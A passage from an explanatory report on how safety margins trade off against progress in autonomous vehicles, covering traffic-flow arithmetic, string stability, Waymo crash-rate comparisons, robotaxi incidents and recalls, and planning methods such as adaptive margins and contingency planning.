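A cut-in causes only a small direct delay. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s with a 40-metre gap and a 5-metre car enters in the middle, 17.5 metres remain on each side. The car behind has to fall back 22.5 metres to restore its gap. Driving 2 m/s slower, it does this in 11 seconds and arrives 1.1 seconds later. Twenty such cut-ins add 22 seconds to the trip, or somewhat more if the entering drivers also drop back. A car that gives way to everyone who cuts in is therefore slower, but it doesn't keep falling back indefinitely.

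How the car restores its gap matters more. For most of those 11 seconds, it has less than its chosen margin. If it tries to restore the full gap at once, it has to brake hard, and the drivers behind have to react. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that planners add at least 2 metres of buffer when a car in the next lane might cut in. The vehicle would then brake earlier, but it would also leave 2 more metres for the next driver to move into. They did not test how drivers would respond.

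*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) separates two kinds of lane change in a mathematical model. A contested cut-in uses a gap that is long enough to be worth taking but so short that the driver behind must yield. A regular lane change uses a gap so long that nobody has to brake. Contested cut-ins disrupt the traffic behind for longer, because the braking travels back along the lane. In this model, a medium gap can therefore be worse for traffic than either a short gap that nobody tries to enter or a long one. The long gap loses its advantage if the car brakes to rebuild it. The model has not been tested against field data on this point.

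### How many cars a lane can carry

Longer gaps also mean fewer cars on the road. If every car in a lane has length L, travels at speed v and keeps the same gap, the number that pass a point each hour is

flow = 3,600 × v / (L + gap)

A lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 20 m/s carries about 2,670 cars an hour with gaps of 22 metres, 1,590 with gaps of 40.4 metres, and 1,170 with gaps of 56.5 metres. These gaps are three of the minimum distances that the RSS formula gave for this speed, and they differ only in the assumed reaction time and braking. The lane's capacity falls by more than half between the most and least optimistic assumptions.

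The effect of speed depends on the type of margin.

| Speed | Flow with a two-second gap | Flow with the RSS distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1,440 per hour | 1,880 per hour |
| 20 m/s | 1,600 per hour | 1,590 per hour |
| 30 m/s | 1,660 per hour | 1,280 per hour |
| 40 m/s | 1,690 per hour | 1,060 per hour |

If cars keep a fixed time headway, a road carries slightly more cars per hour as traffic speeds up, because the length of the cars matters less. The RSS distance grows faster than speed, so a motorway full of cars that kept this distance would carry the most traffic at about 33 km/h, and any higher speed would lower the flow.

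A few cautious cars reduce a lane's capacity only slightly. The Federal Highway Administration's fitted values imply that ordinary drivers at 20 m/s keep a gap of about 33 metres, which gives a capacity of 1,900 cars an hour. If one car in ten kept 40.4 metres instead, the lane would carry 1,870 cars an hour, and if half did, it would carry 1,730. This assumes that nobody moves into the longer gaps. Cut-ins would recover some of the lost capacity, but they would also cause braking.

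The lost capacity matters only when the road is nearly full. If 1,750 cars an hour arrive at a lane that can carry 1,900, no lasting queue forms. If the lane can carry only 1,590, the queue grows by 160 cars every hour, and a driver who arrives at the end of the first hour waits about six minutes.

Caution at a junction delays other people too. In the previous section's example of a road with 900 vehicles an hour, requiring a gap of 10 seconds instead of 6 added 27 seconds to a car's average wait. If five drivers are queuing behind it, the extra wait delays the six vehicles by a total of 162 seconds. A test that measures only the ego vehicle's progress misses five sixths of that delay.

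Field evidence on traffic flow comes mostly from adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance system that holds a set speed and slows down to keep a chosen gap behind the vehicle ahead. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews these tests. In a 2008 study, 20 Volkswagen Passats drove for six months. With the system switched on, speeds and headways varied less, but the average headway was longer. In a 2017 study, eight people drove four car models in heavy traffic. The systems kept longer gaps than the human drivers, which would reduce the capacity of a busy road. Both studies are small, and the lower capacity is inferred from the measured gaps.

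### How a small slowdown grows along a line of cars

The formula for flow assumes that everyone drives at a steady speed. In practice, drivers often slow down briefly, and each car behind has to respond. A line of cars is string stable if every such disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car. If some disturbances grow, light braking at the front can stop traffic further back.

A simple model of adaptive cruise control shows how the margin enters:

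acceleration = k₁ × (gap − s₀ − T × v) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − v)

Here v is the car's own speed, s₀ its standstill gap and T its headway setting in seconds. The number k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and k₂ how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. If all the cars are identical and respond without delay, small disturbances never grow as long as

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

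A longer headway therefore helps stability, and so does a stronger response. With k₁ = 0.1, the headway has to be at least 2.9 seconds if k₂ = 0.2, but only 1.7 seconds if k₂ = 0.5. At 20 m/s, and ignoring s₀, the shorter headway allows about 1,850 cars an hour instead of 1,140. A real car also reacts with a delay, which makes stability harder.

With the weaker response and a headway of 1.5 seconds, which is too short, a line of cars can absorb short disturbances but amplify long ones. If the car in front slows down and speeds up in a 26-second cycle, the next car's speed varies by 18% more, and after ten cars a variation of 1 m/s has grown to more than 5 m/s. If the cycle lasts only 13 seconds, each car's speed varies about 35% less than that of the car in front.

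In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) tested whether disturbances would grow along a line of cars using the adaptive cruise control of a 2015 luxury electric car. They recorded the car following another vehicle at its shortest and longest following settings, and for each setting fitted a model that responds to the gap and the speed difference. Both fitted models were string unstable. Even the longest gap the driver could select did not prevent every disturbance from growing, although lines of moderate length still damped some of them. The study covered only one car, and the result depends on how well the model fits it.

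The 2025 review also describes a 2021 experiment in which two cars with adaptive cruise control followed a human driver and were string unstable, with speed swings that grew in longer lines. In another experiment, lane changes by surrounding drivers made it hard to keep the line together. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) simulated lines of cars at different following settings. The system could drop out partway down the line, either because a car fell below its minimum operating speed or because the gap to the car ahead reached zero.

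These results concern adaptive cruise control that responds only to the vehicle directly ahead. A robotaxi that can see several vehicles ahead could slow earlier and more gently, as an attentive driver does, and damp a disturbance without a longer gap. The results therefore can't show whether a line of robotaxis would be stable.

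## What have robotaxis on public roads shown?

Robotaxi companies don't publish the margins their cars keep, so outsiders have to judge the trade-off from crash rates, complaints and recalls. Most of the evidence is about Waymo, which runs the largest US fleet and is the only operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate crash rates.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. On its online safety hub, Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on ordinary streets in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police records, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury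 figure, because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts follow from the hub's published rates and percentages. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

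The reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, at 48%, with 88 compared with an expected 169. In most of these, another driver hits the Waymo, so the Waymo's safety margin does less to prevent them.

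The hub is Waymo's own analysis, although it uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. The independent study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cited in the previous section, found that Waymo's overall rate of police-reportable crashes through 2024 was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

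### How far the benchmark matters

Teoh and colleagues calculate that human drivers in San Francisco are involved in 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo's hub uses a benchmark of 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains almost the whole gap between the two benchmarks. It raises Teoh and colleagues' Phoenix figure from 1.33 to 1.96, and Waymo uses 1.95. In San Francisco, the same correction raises their figure only to 1.87.

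Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. The IIHS benchmark averages over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach seems fairer for a taxi service, but its result depends heavily on how well the weighting works. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury-crash rate is 76% below the human benchmark in the IIHS data and 90% below the one on the hub.

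Critics also object to comparing robotaxis with human drivers as a whole. Human crash rates include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that these rates set far too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average driver doesn't make a robotaxi safe, but they defend the average as a measure of how people drive. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles those people drive.

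Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because there are fewer people to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. The human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo considers this too few for a separate result and counts deaths together with serious injuries.

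Hawkins, The Verge's transportation editor, reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no contact, such as the delay when a stopped car blocks an ambulance.

### Cars that would not move

Complaints about blocked streets began well before the fleets were large. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes more than 60 reports by the San Francisco Fire Department on cars run by Waymo or Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi company. The reports covered part of 2023, when the two companies drove a little over 4 million miles in the city, or about one report for every 67,000 miles. Some incidents were minor, but in one a Cruise car was stuck for more than six minutes at an emergency scene.

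Treating a stop as the default safe response is a problem because a stationary car can be safe for its passengers and still endanger someone else. Bansal and colleagues' safety layer, for instance, counts a safe stop as meeting the safety requirement regardless of what is waiting behind the car.

A manoeuvre meant to clear the road can be dangerous. In October 2023 a human driver's car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. Cruise halted its driverless operations that month.

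The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has since taken up emergency crews' complaints. In an open letter to the industry, quoted in Live in the Future, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison described a "clear pattern" of autonomous vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognise signals such as flashing lights.

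The largest blockage came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city and held up traffic behind them, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But it said a car sometimes requests that a remote worker confirm its reading of the scene before it proceeds. The outage caused so many requests at once that the replies came late, and the cars waited in the road.

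Suppose 30 remote workers can each answer one request a minute. If 20 requests arrive every minute, no lasting queue forms. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and a car that sends a request after 20 minutes will wait another 20 minutes for an answer. A rule that delays a car by a few seconds when one light fails can therefore block streets across a city when all the lights fail together. Waymo said it would send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

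The cars in this case stopped because they didn't reach the level of certainty they required before moving, not because a safety distance was too large. Like a larger safety margin, a higher certainty threshold prevents some mistakes but leaves more cars waiting.

### "Confidently assertive" driving

By then Waymo had already made its cars drive less cautiously. In late 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had begun changing lanes more forcefully and moving off sooner at crossings. A Waymo manager called the new style "confidently assertive". The company said it made the change because very passive cars disrupt the traffic around them, and because it could not otherwise expand in a busy city like San Francisco.

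Waiting times at junctions support this argument. In the earlier example of a road with 900 vehicles an hour, accepting a gap of 8 seconds instead of 10 roughly halves the average wait.

But people also reported rolling stops and illegal U-turns. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. An illegal U-turn may leave plenty of room for everyone, so it doesn't necessarily show that the car kept a small safety margin. Waymo has not explained whether such violations came from the new driving style or from ordinary errors.

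### Tesla's selectable profiles

Tesla lets the driver choose how assertive the car is. Its Full Self-Driving software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. In 2021 a test version offered three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive. The Assertive profile followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often.

Some profiles also let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The car did this only if it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. In February 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and removed the function with a software update. It knew of no crashes that the function had caused.

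The physical margin was not obviously too small. At 5.6 miles per hour (2.5 m/s), a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 1.8 metres. Rolling through saved only about one second compared with slowing from that speed to a stop at 3 m/s² and pulling away at 2 m/s². A full stop also gives the car longer to notice something it has missed, such as a cyclist behind a parked van, and the conditions for rolling through were reliable only if the car had missed nothing.

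Tesla kept its driving profiles, which in autumn 2025 ranged from Sloth, the slowest, to Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others. NHTSA asked the company for information about Mad Max and, in the same month, opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes.

Drivers choose their own profile, so comparing crash rates between profiles in otherwise identical cars is not a fair test of assertiveness. Someone who picks Mad Max probably differs from someone who picks Sloth in attention, hurry and choice of road, and a higher crash rate under Mad Max could come from those differences rather than the profile. A fair test would have to assign profiles at random.

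### Did crashes rise after Waymo's change?

No public data compare Waymo's crash rates before and after the change in driving style. The company has not said when the change happened, and it probably came over several software updates. Waymo also pools data from all software versions on its hub, because splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics.

Comparing two editions of the hub gives a rough substitute. Waymo's edition for the period up to September 2025 implies 94 injury crashes. Subtracting its figures from those up to June 2026 gives the figures for the nine months in between.

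| Area | Injury crashes to September 2025 | Per million miles | Injury crashes, October 2025 to June 2026 | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 34 | 0.88 | 21 | 0.48 |
| Phoenix | 33 | 0.58 | 19 | 0.53 |
| Los Angeles | 23 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.84 |
| Austin | 4 | 0.63 | 7 | 0.48 |
| Atlanta | – | – | 7 | 0.81 |
| All areas | 94 | 0.74 | 89 | 0.62 |

The overall injury rate in the second period was 0.84 times the rate in the first, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 1.12. A rise of more than about 12% is therefore unlikely, but chance alone could explain the fall.

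Nearly all of the fall was in the Bay Area. The combined rate elsewhere was 0.68 in both periods. The human benchmark for the Bay Area also fell between the two editions, from 7.91 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Either Waymo's cars spent more time on quieter streets or the company revised the benchmark. Relative to the benchmark, the Bay Area rate fell by about 23% instead of 45%, and that difference could also be due to chance.

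The dividing line at October 2025 is also rough, because some cars were probably driving more assertively before then, so the first period mixes both styles. Going further back would not help, because Waymo seems to have changed what it counts. An example on its website uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, but the edition for 127.2 million miles has only 39. If both counts used the same method, there would have been only 5 crashes in the next 56 million miles, which is implausibly few.

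A small effect, such as a 10% rise in injury crashes, would be very hard to detect. Doing so reliably would take about 1,700 injury crashes in each period being compared, or roughly 2.5 billion miles per period. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace each period would last about 12 years.

Minor collisions are more common and would give an answer sooner, but NHTSA changed its reporting rules in 2025. Teoh and colleagues explain that companies previously had to report almost any contact, but from 16 June they had to report property damage only above a threshold. Reports of minor collisions would have fallen that year even if the cars had driven as before.

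Waymo already publishes a list of its crashes with their dates and places. If it added the dates of major changes in driving style and the miles driven each month, outsiders could test much better how those changes affected crashes. The hub also has no figures for trip times, blocked streets or abandoned rides, so there is no public measure of how much the assertive style helped the cars reach their destinations.

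### A child near a school

A crash in January 2026 concerned the size of a margin. A Waymo hit a nine-year-old child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo reported that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before contact. Waymo estimated, using a model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

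The comparison with a human driver measures how quickly the car reacted, not whether it should have been going slower. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount whatever its starting speed. Here that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253, which is about 15.9². If the car had been driving at just under 16 miles per hour, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached the child.

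Driving one mile per hour slower would therefore have prevented this crash, but nobody could have known that in advance, and avoiding a child who ran out a little later would have required an even lower speed. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened its own investigation.

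### School buses and closed freeways

Most of Waymo's recent recalls came from a different kind of failure. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Austin's school district reported at least 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, which meant a software update and a formal notice to the regulator. The district reported more violations after the company had updated its cars.

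In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles because their software could take them into closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Incidents continued after the June recall. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass police officers running a traffic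 break, in which patrol cars hold back all lanes to slow or stop traffic.

Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

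On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says Waymo had no final remedy when it filed. Waymo said none of the closed-lane cases had led to a collision or injury, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

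A wider margin would not have kept these cars out of the closed lanes. Suppose cones stand 15 metres apart along the edge of a closed lane. A car 2 metres wide can pass between two of them with more than 6 metres on each side. A margin large enough to close that gap would also stop the car from using the open lane beside the cones. The car has to recognise that a row of cones closes off the whole lane.

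Some of the other incidents are harder to sort because the public accounts are brief, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

| Incident | Main problem | Likely effect of a larger margin |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at dark traffic lights | Too much certainty required | More blocked junctions |
| Child hit near a school | Speed past a hidden stretch of road | A milder crash or none |
| Rolling stops | Assertiveness | Fewer of them |
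| Illegal U-turns | Traffic rules | Little |
| Passing stopped school buses | Understanding the scene | Little |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Understanding the scene | None |
| Trying to pass a police traffic break | Understanding the scene, perhaps assertiveness | A later attempt to pass |
| Moving off against police hand signals | Understanding the scene | Little |

The two kinds of problem can combine, as in the traffic break. A car that does not recognize what the police are doing detects only slow vehicles ahead. If it is cautious, it may stay behind them and do the right thing by accident, whereas an assertive car tries to pass. Making a car more assertive can therefore expose mistakes that its caution used to hide, even if it still keeps safe distances.

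Crash rates reflect almost none of this, because the closed-lane cases involved no collisions and both the hub and the IIHS study exclude freeways. As of early December 2026, Waymo's cars were still off the freeways, and the California ban will stay in force until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

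## Can a vehicle become safer without losing progress?

An engineer can run one controller on the same routes with different margins and plot the collision rate against the travel time. The best results form a trade-off curve, which shows the most progress this controller can achieve at each level of collision risk. Changing the margin moves the vehicle along the curve. Better information or better planning can shift the curve, making the vehicle safer at the same speed or faster at the same risk.

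At some settings, a vehicle can become safer without losing progress. For example, the first half-metre of margin did not reduce the progress of Boldrer and colleagues' drones in open air. Comparing a rival with a poorly tuned controller can therefore make the rival look better than it is.

### Telling the two apart

*SAFER* (2026) describes a planner for simulated cars that uses a learned traffic model to predict the outcomes of many candidate manoeuvres. It also reports the effects of one round of collecting more data and retraining.

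| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Vehicle collisions per 100 km | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Runs in which the car got blocked | 6.6% | 11.0% |
| Share of the route completed | 96.7% | 95.0% |

The retrained car was safer but got stuck more often, and its overall driving score rose by only 0.03, which could be chance. A larger margin on the old planner might have had the same effect or blocked the car even more often. Finding out would require testing the old planner with that margin.

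A fair test compares methods at the same collision rate or the same clearance. Suppose planner A crosses a town in 20 minutes with 4 collisions per 1,000 trips, and planner B takes 22 minutes with 2. To compare them, an engineer can enlarge A's margin until A also has 2 collisions per 1,000 trips. If A then takes 25 minutes, B has the better trade-off between collisions and travel time. If A takes 21 minutes, B was safer only because it was more cautious. The roundabout test by Beklaryan and colleagues made this kind of comparison by matching nominal clearance.

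Comparing methods at the same safety target is less strict than comparing them at the same achieved safety. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) gave several methods the same target probability of choosing a safe path. The paper's own methods stayed close to the intended path, while the others took wider detours, and two of the others found no acceptable path at a target of 99%. But the other methods also exceeded their safety targets, so part of their extra distance made them safer.

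Removing one component of a method at a time can also show what each one does. Hu and colleagues did this on 36 simulated routes with their method for checking a neural network's candidate paths. Without the check that the car's outline stays clear of other road users, the car drove almost exactly as far but had 17 collisions instead of 10, so that check shifts the curve of collisions against progress. Removing the reward for progress moved the car along the curve, with only 2 collisions but much less progress. On 220 routes, adding the whole method to an existing planner cut collisions from 117 to 97, even though the car drove about 21% further.

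### Margins that follow the uncertainty

A fixed margin has to be large enough for bad conditions, so it is too large in good ones. Suppose a car's distance errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres in dry weather and 0.4 metres in rain, and it rains 10% of the time. An adaptive margin of three standard deviations is 0.3 metres when dry and 1.2 metres in rain, or 0.39 metres on average. If the errors are Gaussian, a fixed margin would have to be about 0.88 metres to give the same overall risk. A car 2 metres wide has 0.75 metres on each side in a 3.5-metre gap, so it could use the gap in dry weather with the adaptive margin but never with the fixed one.

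Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, simulated a driver who held the throttle fully open towards a stationary cyclist about 225 metres along the road, while a safety system overrode the driver. With no allowance for errors in its model of the car, the system let the car hit the cyclist. A fixed allowance, which made the system assume weaker brakes, prevented the crash. A third version tightened its limits as the car approached. It let the car go faster than the fixed allowance did for the first 200 metres, then kept it slower near the cyclist. This was a single scenario, so it illustrates how a vehicle can become safer without losing progress but doesn't measure the gain.

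Newer methods estimate the uncertainty while the vehicle moves. The controller in *ATOM-CBF* (2025) sets its allowance for perception errors as

allowance = calibrated error ratio × current uncertainty

The calibrated ratio comes from past errors, and a separate module estimates the uncertainty of each new sensor reading. If a reading is twice as uncertain as usual, the allowance doubles.

In *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025), a simulated car switches between two barriers instead. It uses a relaxed barrier until a monitor detects that its safety margin has deteriorated or that the relaxed controller has no solution. It then switches to a stricter barrier based on CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes. In the hardest case, with 5 metres of uncertainty about a pedestrian's position, the car avoided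 a collision in 94% to 96% of 300 runs. It also strayed least from its path, by 3.2 to 3.6 metres on average, so the safety did not come from wider detours.

An adaptive margin can also keep a controller from being left with no feasible solution. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) adjusts the free space available to the planner according to the current uncertainty about other road users' intentions, their forecast paths and the vehicle's own position. In 100 simulated trials, its pipeline had no collisions and always found a solution. A predictive controller that ignored uncertainty collided in 36% of trials. One with a chance constraint collided in 10%, and its optimiser found no solution 14.2% of the time.

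A designer can also have the system learn its safety margin in training. *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation* (2026) replaces fixed distance thresholds with a neural network that scores each candidate path for safety and efficiency in its context. Robots using the network reached their goals more often and by more direct routes than robots with fixed thresholds.

### A search-and-rescue robot with three margins

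*PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed margin with an adaptive one on 500 simulated maps. A single robot had 300 steps to find 12 victims in a building where two fires were spreading. The building was a grid of 35 by 35 cells, divided into rooms and corridors. On unstable ground, the robot could slip one cell in a random direction.

All three controllers used model predictive control with the same objective. The ordinary version required only the cells on its planned path to be free. The fixed-margin version also required, at every location, that any cell the robot might slip into be free. The state-dependent version added that requirement only where the robot estimated that a slip was possible.

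That estimate compares how unstable the ground is with how confident the robot is in its map, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin applies while instability exceeds confidence. Suppose the ground has an instability of 0.6, the robot's confidence starts at 0, and each scan closes 40% of the remaining gap to 1. Confidence is 0.4 after one scan and 0.64 after two, so the margin disappears after the second. In one run, the robot waited at a one-cell passage beside a victim, scanned again and went through, whereas the fixed margin ruled out that passage permanently.

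| Controller | Found all victims in time | Found all victims without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 97.2% | 50.2% |
| Fixed margin | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| State-dependent margin | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Without a margin, the robot had at least one collision in 240 of the 500 runs, and in one run it hit walls or other barriers 17 times. With either margin, it never hit a barrier or a victim, but the state-dependent margin let it finish more than twice as many searches as the other. The state-dependent margin therefore shifted the tradeoff curve, allowing more progress at the same rate of these collisions.

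Neither margin kept the robot out of the fire entirely, and the robot with the fixed margin entered burning cells more often than the robot with no margin. Dimša and colleagues suggest this may be because a controller with a margin can reject an escape from a burning cell when the robot could slip back into the flames.

On maps that both controllers completed, the state-dependent margin was on average 13 steps faster than the fixed one and 14 steps slower than no margin. These averages exclude runs that timed out, so they understate the delay caused by the fixed margin. The state-dependent margin also completed 15.6 percentage points fewer searches than no margin, which might matter more than avoiding collisions if the robot is cheap and the victims have little time.

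The adaptive controller had an advantage in the simulation because it estimated the risk of slipping with the same formula that the simulator used to decide when the robot slipped. Only wrong measurements could therefore mislead it. Dimša and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on 250 maps. With measurement errors of up to 0.2, the robot hit no barriers or victims. With errors of up to 0.4, it hit one or the other in 9 runs (3.6%), probably because the controller switched the margin off too early when the ground looked firmer than it was. Even then, the robot finished 75.2% of searches without such a collision, compared with 39.2% for the fixed margin with perfect measurements.

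### Keeping a way out

Contingency planning reduces the progress a vehicle loses to caution by postponing a decision until the vehicle knows more. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 60 metres from a junction, and an oncoming driver may wait or turn across its path.

| Time before the car decides | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 1.9 m/s² |
| 1 s | 45 m | 2.5 m/s² |
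| 2 s | 30 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 3 s | 15 m | 7.5 m/s² |

When another driver might turn across the car's path, a planner that prepares only for the turn brakes at once and loses time whenever the driver waits. If it instead assumes the driver will wait, it may brake too late when the driver turns. A contingency planner commits only to the next two seconds at constant speed, which are safe whatever the driver does, and prepares both to stop if the driver turns and to drive on if not. If braking is limited to 4 m/s², the car can postpone the decision for 2.1 seconds.

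Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review this approach and contrast it with reactive methods, which switch to a fallback only after detecting danger. In their terms, the shared part of the plan is the trunk, and the moment when the continuations separate is the branching time. *CoPlanner* (2025) samples several possible versions of the next few moments and several longer futures for each. It then looks for a plan with a single opening segment that works well across those futures.

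Contingency planners prepare a fallback path for a bad case. The planner in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) optimises a normal path that avoids where other vehicles will probably be, together with a fallback path that avoids everywhere they could be. Giving the fallback more weight makes the car more cautious, so this planner also has a trade-off curve between safety and progress.

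Postponing the decision can also mean braking harder later. In the example, waiting two seconds doubles the braking needed if the driver does turn, which leaves less room for anyone following behind. The method also depends on the driver's intention becoming clear by the branching time. If the plan assumes this will happen after two seconds but the driver commits only after three, the car must brake at 7.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop. Zheng and colleagues regard this mismatch between assumed and actual events as a fundamental difficulty. The plan also covers only the possibilities its designers included, so it offers no protection against a cyclist who appears in none of its branches.

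### Expecting others to react

*INTERACT* (2026) simplifies Trautman and Krause's joint forecast, which lets a robot expect people to make room, and applies it to cars. Its planner considers a few intended maneuvers, such as merging ahead of or behind another car, and makes one forecast for each of how surrounding drivers would respond. It then refines the path for each maneuver without repeating the forecast, on the grounds that drivers respond much more to the car's intended maneuver than to its exact path.

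The risk is that the other driver does not respond as forecast. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) simulates a car merging from an on-ramp while another vehicle approaches. Of the four comparison planners, the one that overestimated risk took 11.5 seconds to merge and collided in 10% of its 20 runs. The other three took 7.5 to 9.1 seconds and collided in 15% to 25%. These four planners seem to trade merging time against collisions along roughly one curve, although their collision rates differ by only one to three runs. The paper's own planner adjusts its forecast to what the other driver does. When the approaching driver refused to yield, the planner detected this and delayed the merge.

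The results of simulated tests of such planners depend on how the simulated drivers behave. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-based traffic in the nuPlan benchmark with vehicles trained on human driving. At one junction, a rule-based vehicle took the right of way regardless of the ego vehicle, whereas the trained vehicle yielded as a human driver might. A planner that expects other drivers to cooperate would look reckless in rule-based traffic but sensible in the trained traffic.

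### Telling others the plan

Vehicles can also broadcast their plans by radio, so other vehicles don't have to guess them. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, simulated a motorway on which a car that needs to change lanes asks a car in the next lane to slow down and let it in. In one version, the cars assumed that nearby vehicles would keep their current speed. In the other, they knew the plans of the vehicles around them, including those up to 500 metres ahead.

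Sharing plans raised the share of successful lane changes from 57% to 85% in lighter traffic and from 41% to 79% in denser traffic. Failed attempts in the denser traffic fell from 5.2 to 1.6 per vehicle per hour. An attempt failed if the car gave up its lane change or ran out of time, so the study measures progress and wasted braking rather than collisions. The shared plans were also nearly perfectly accurate, because the researchers computed them with the model that moved the simulated traffic.

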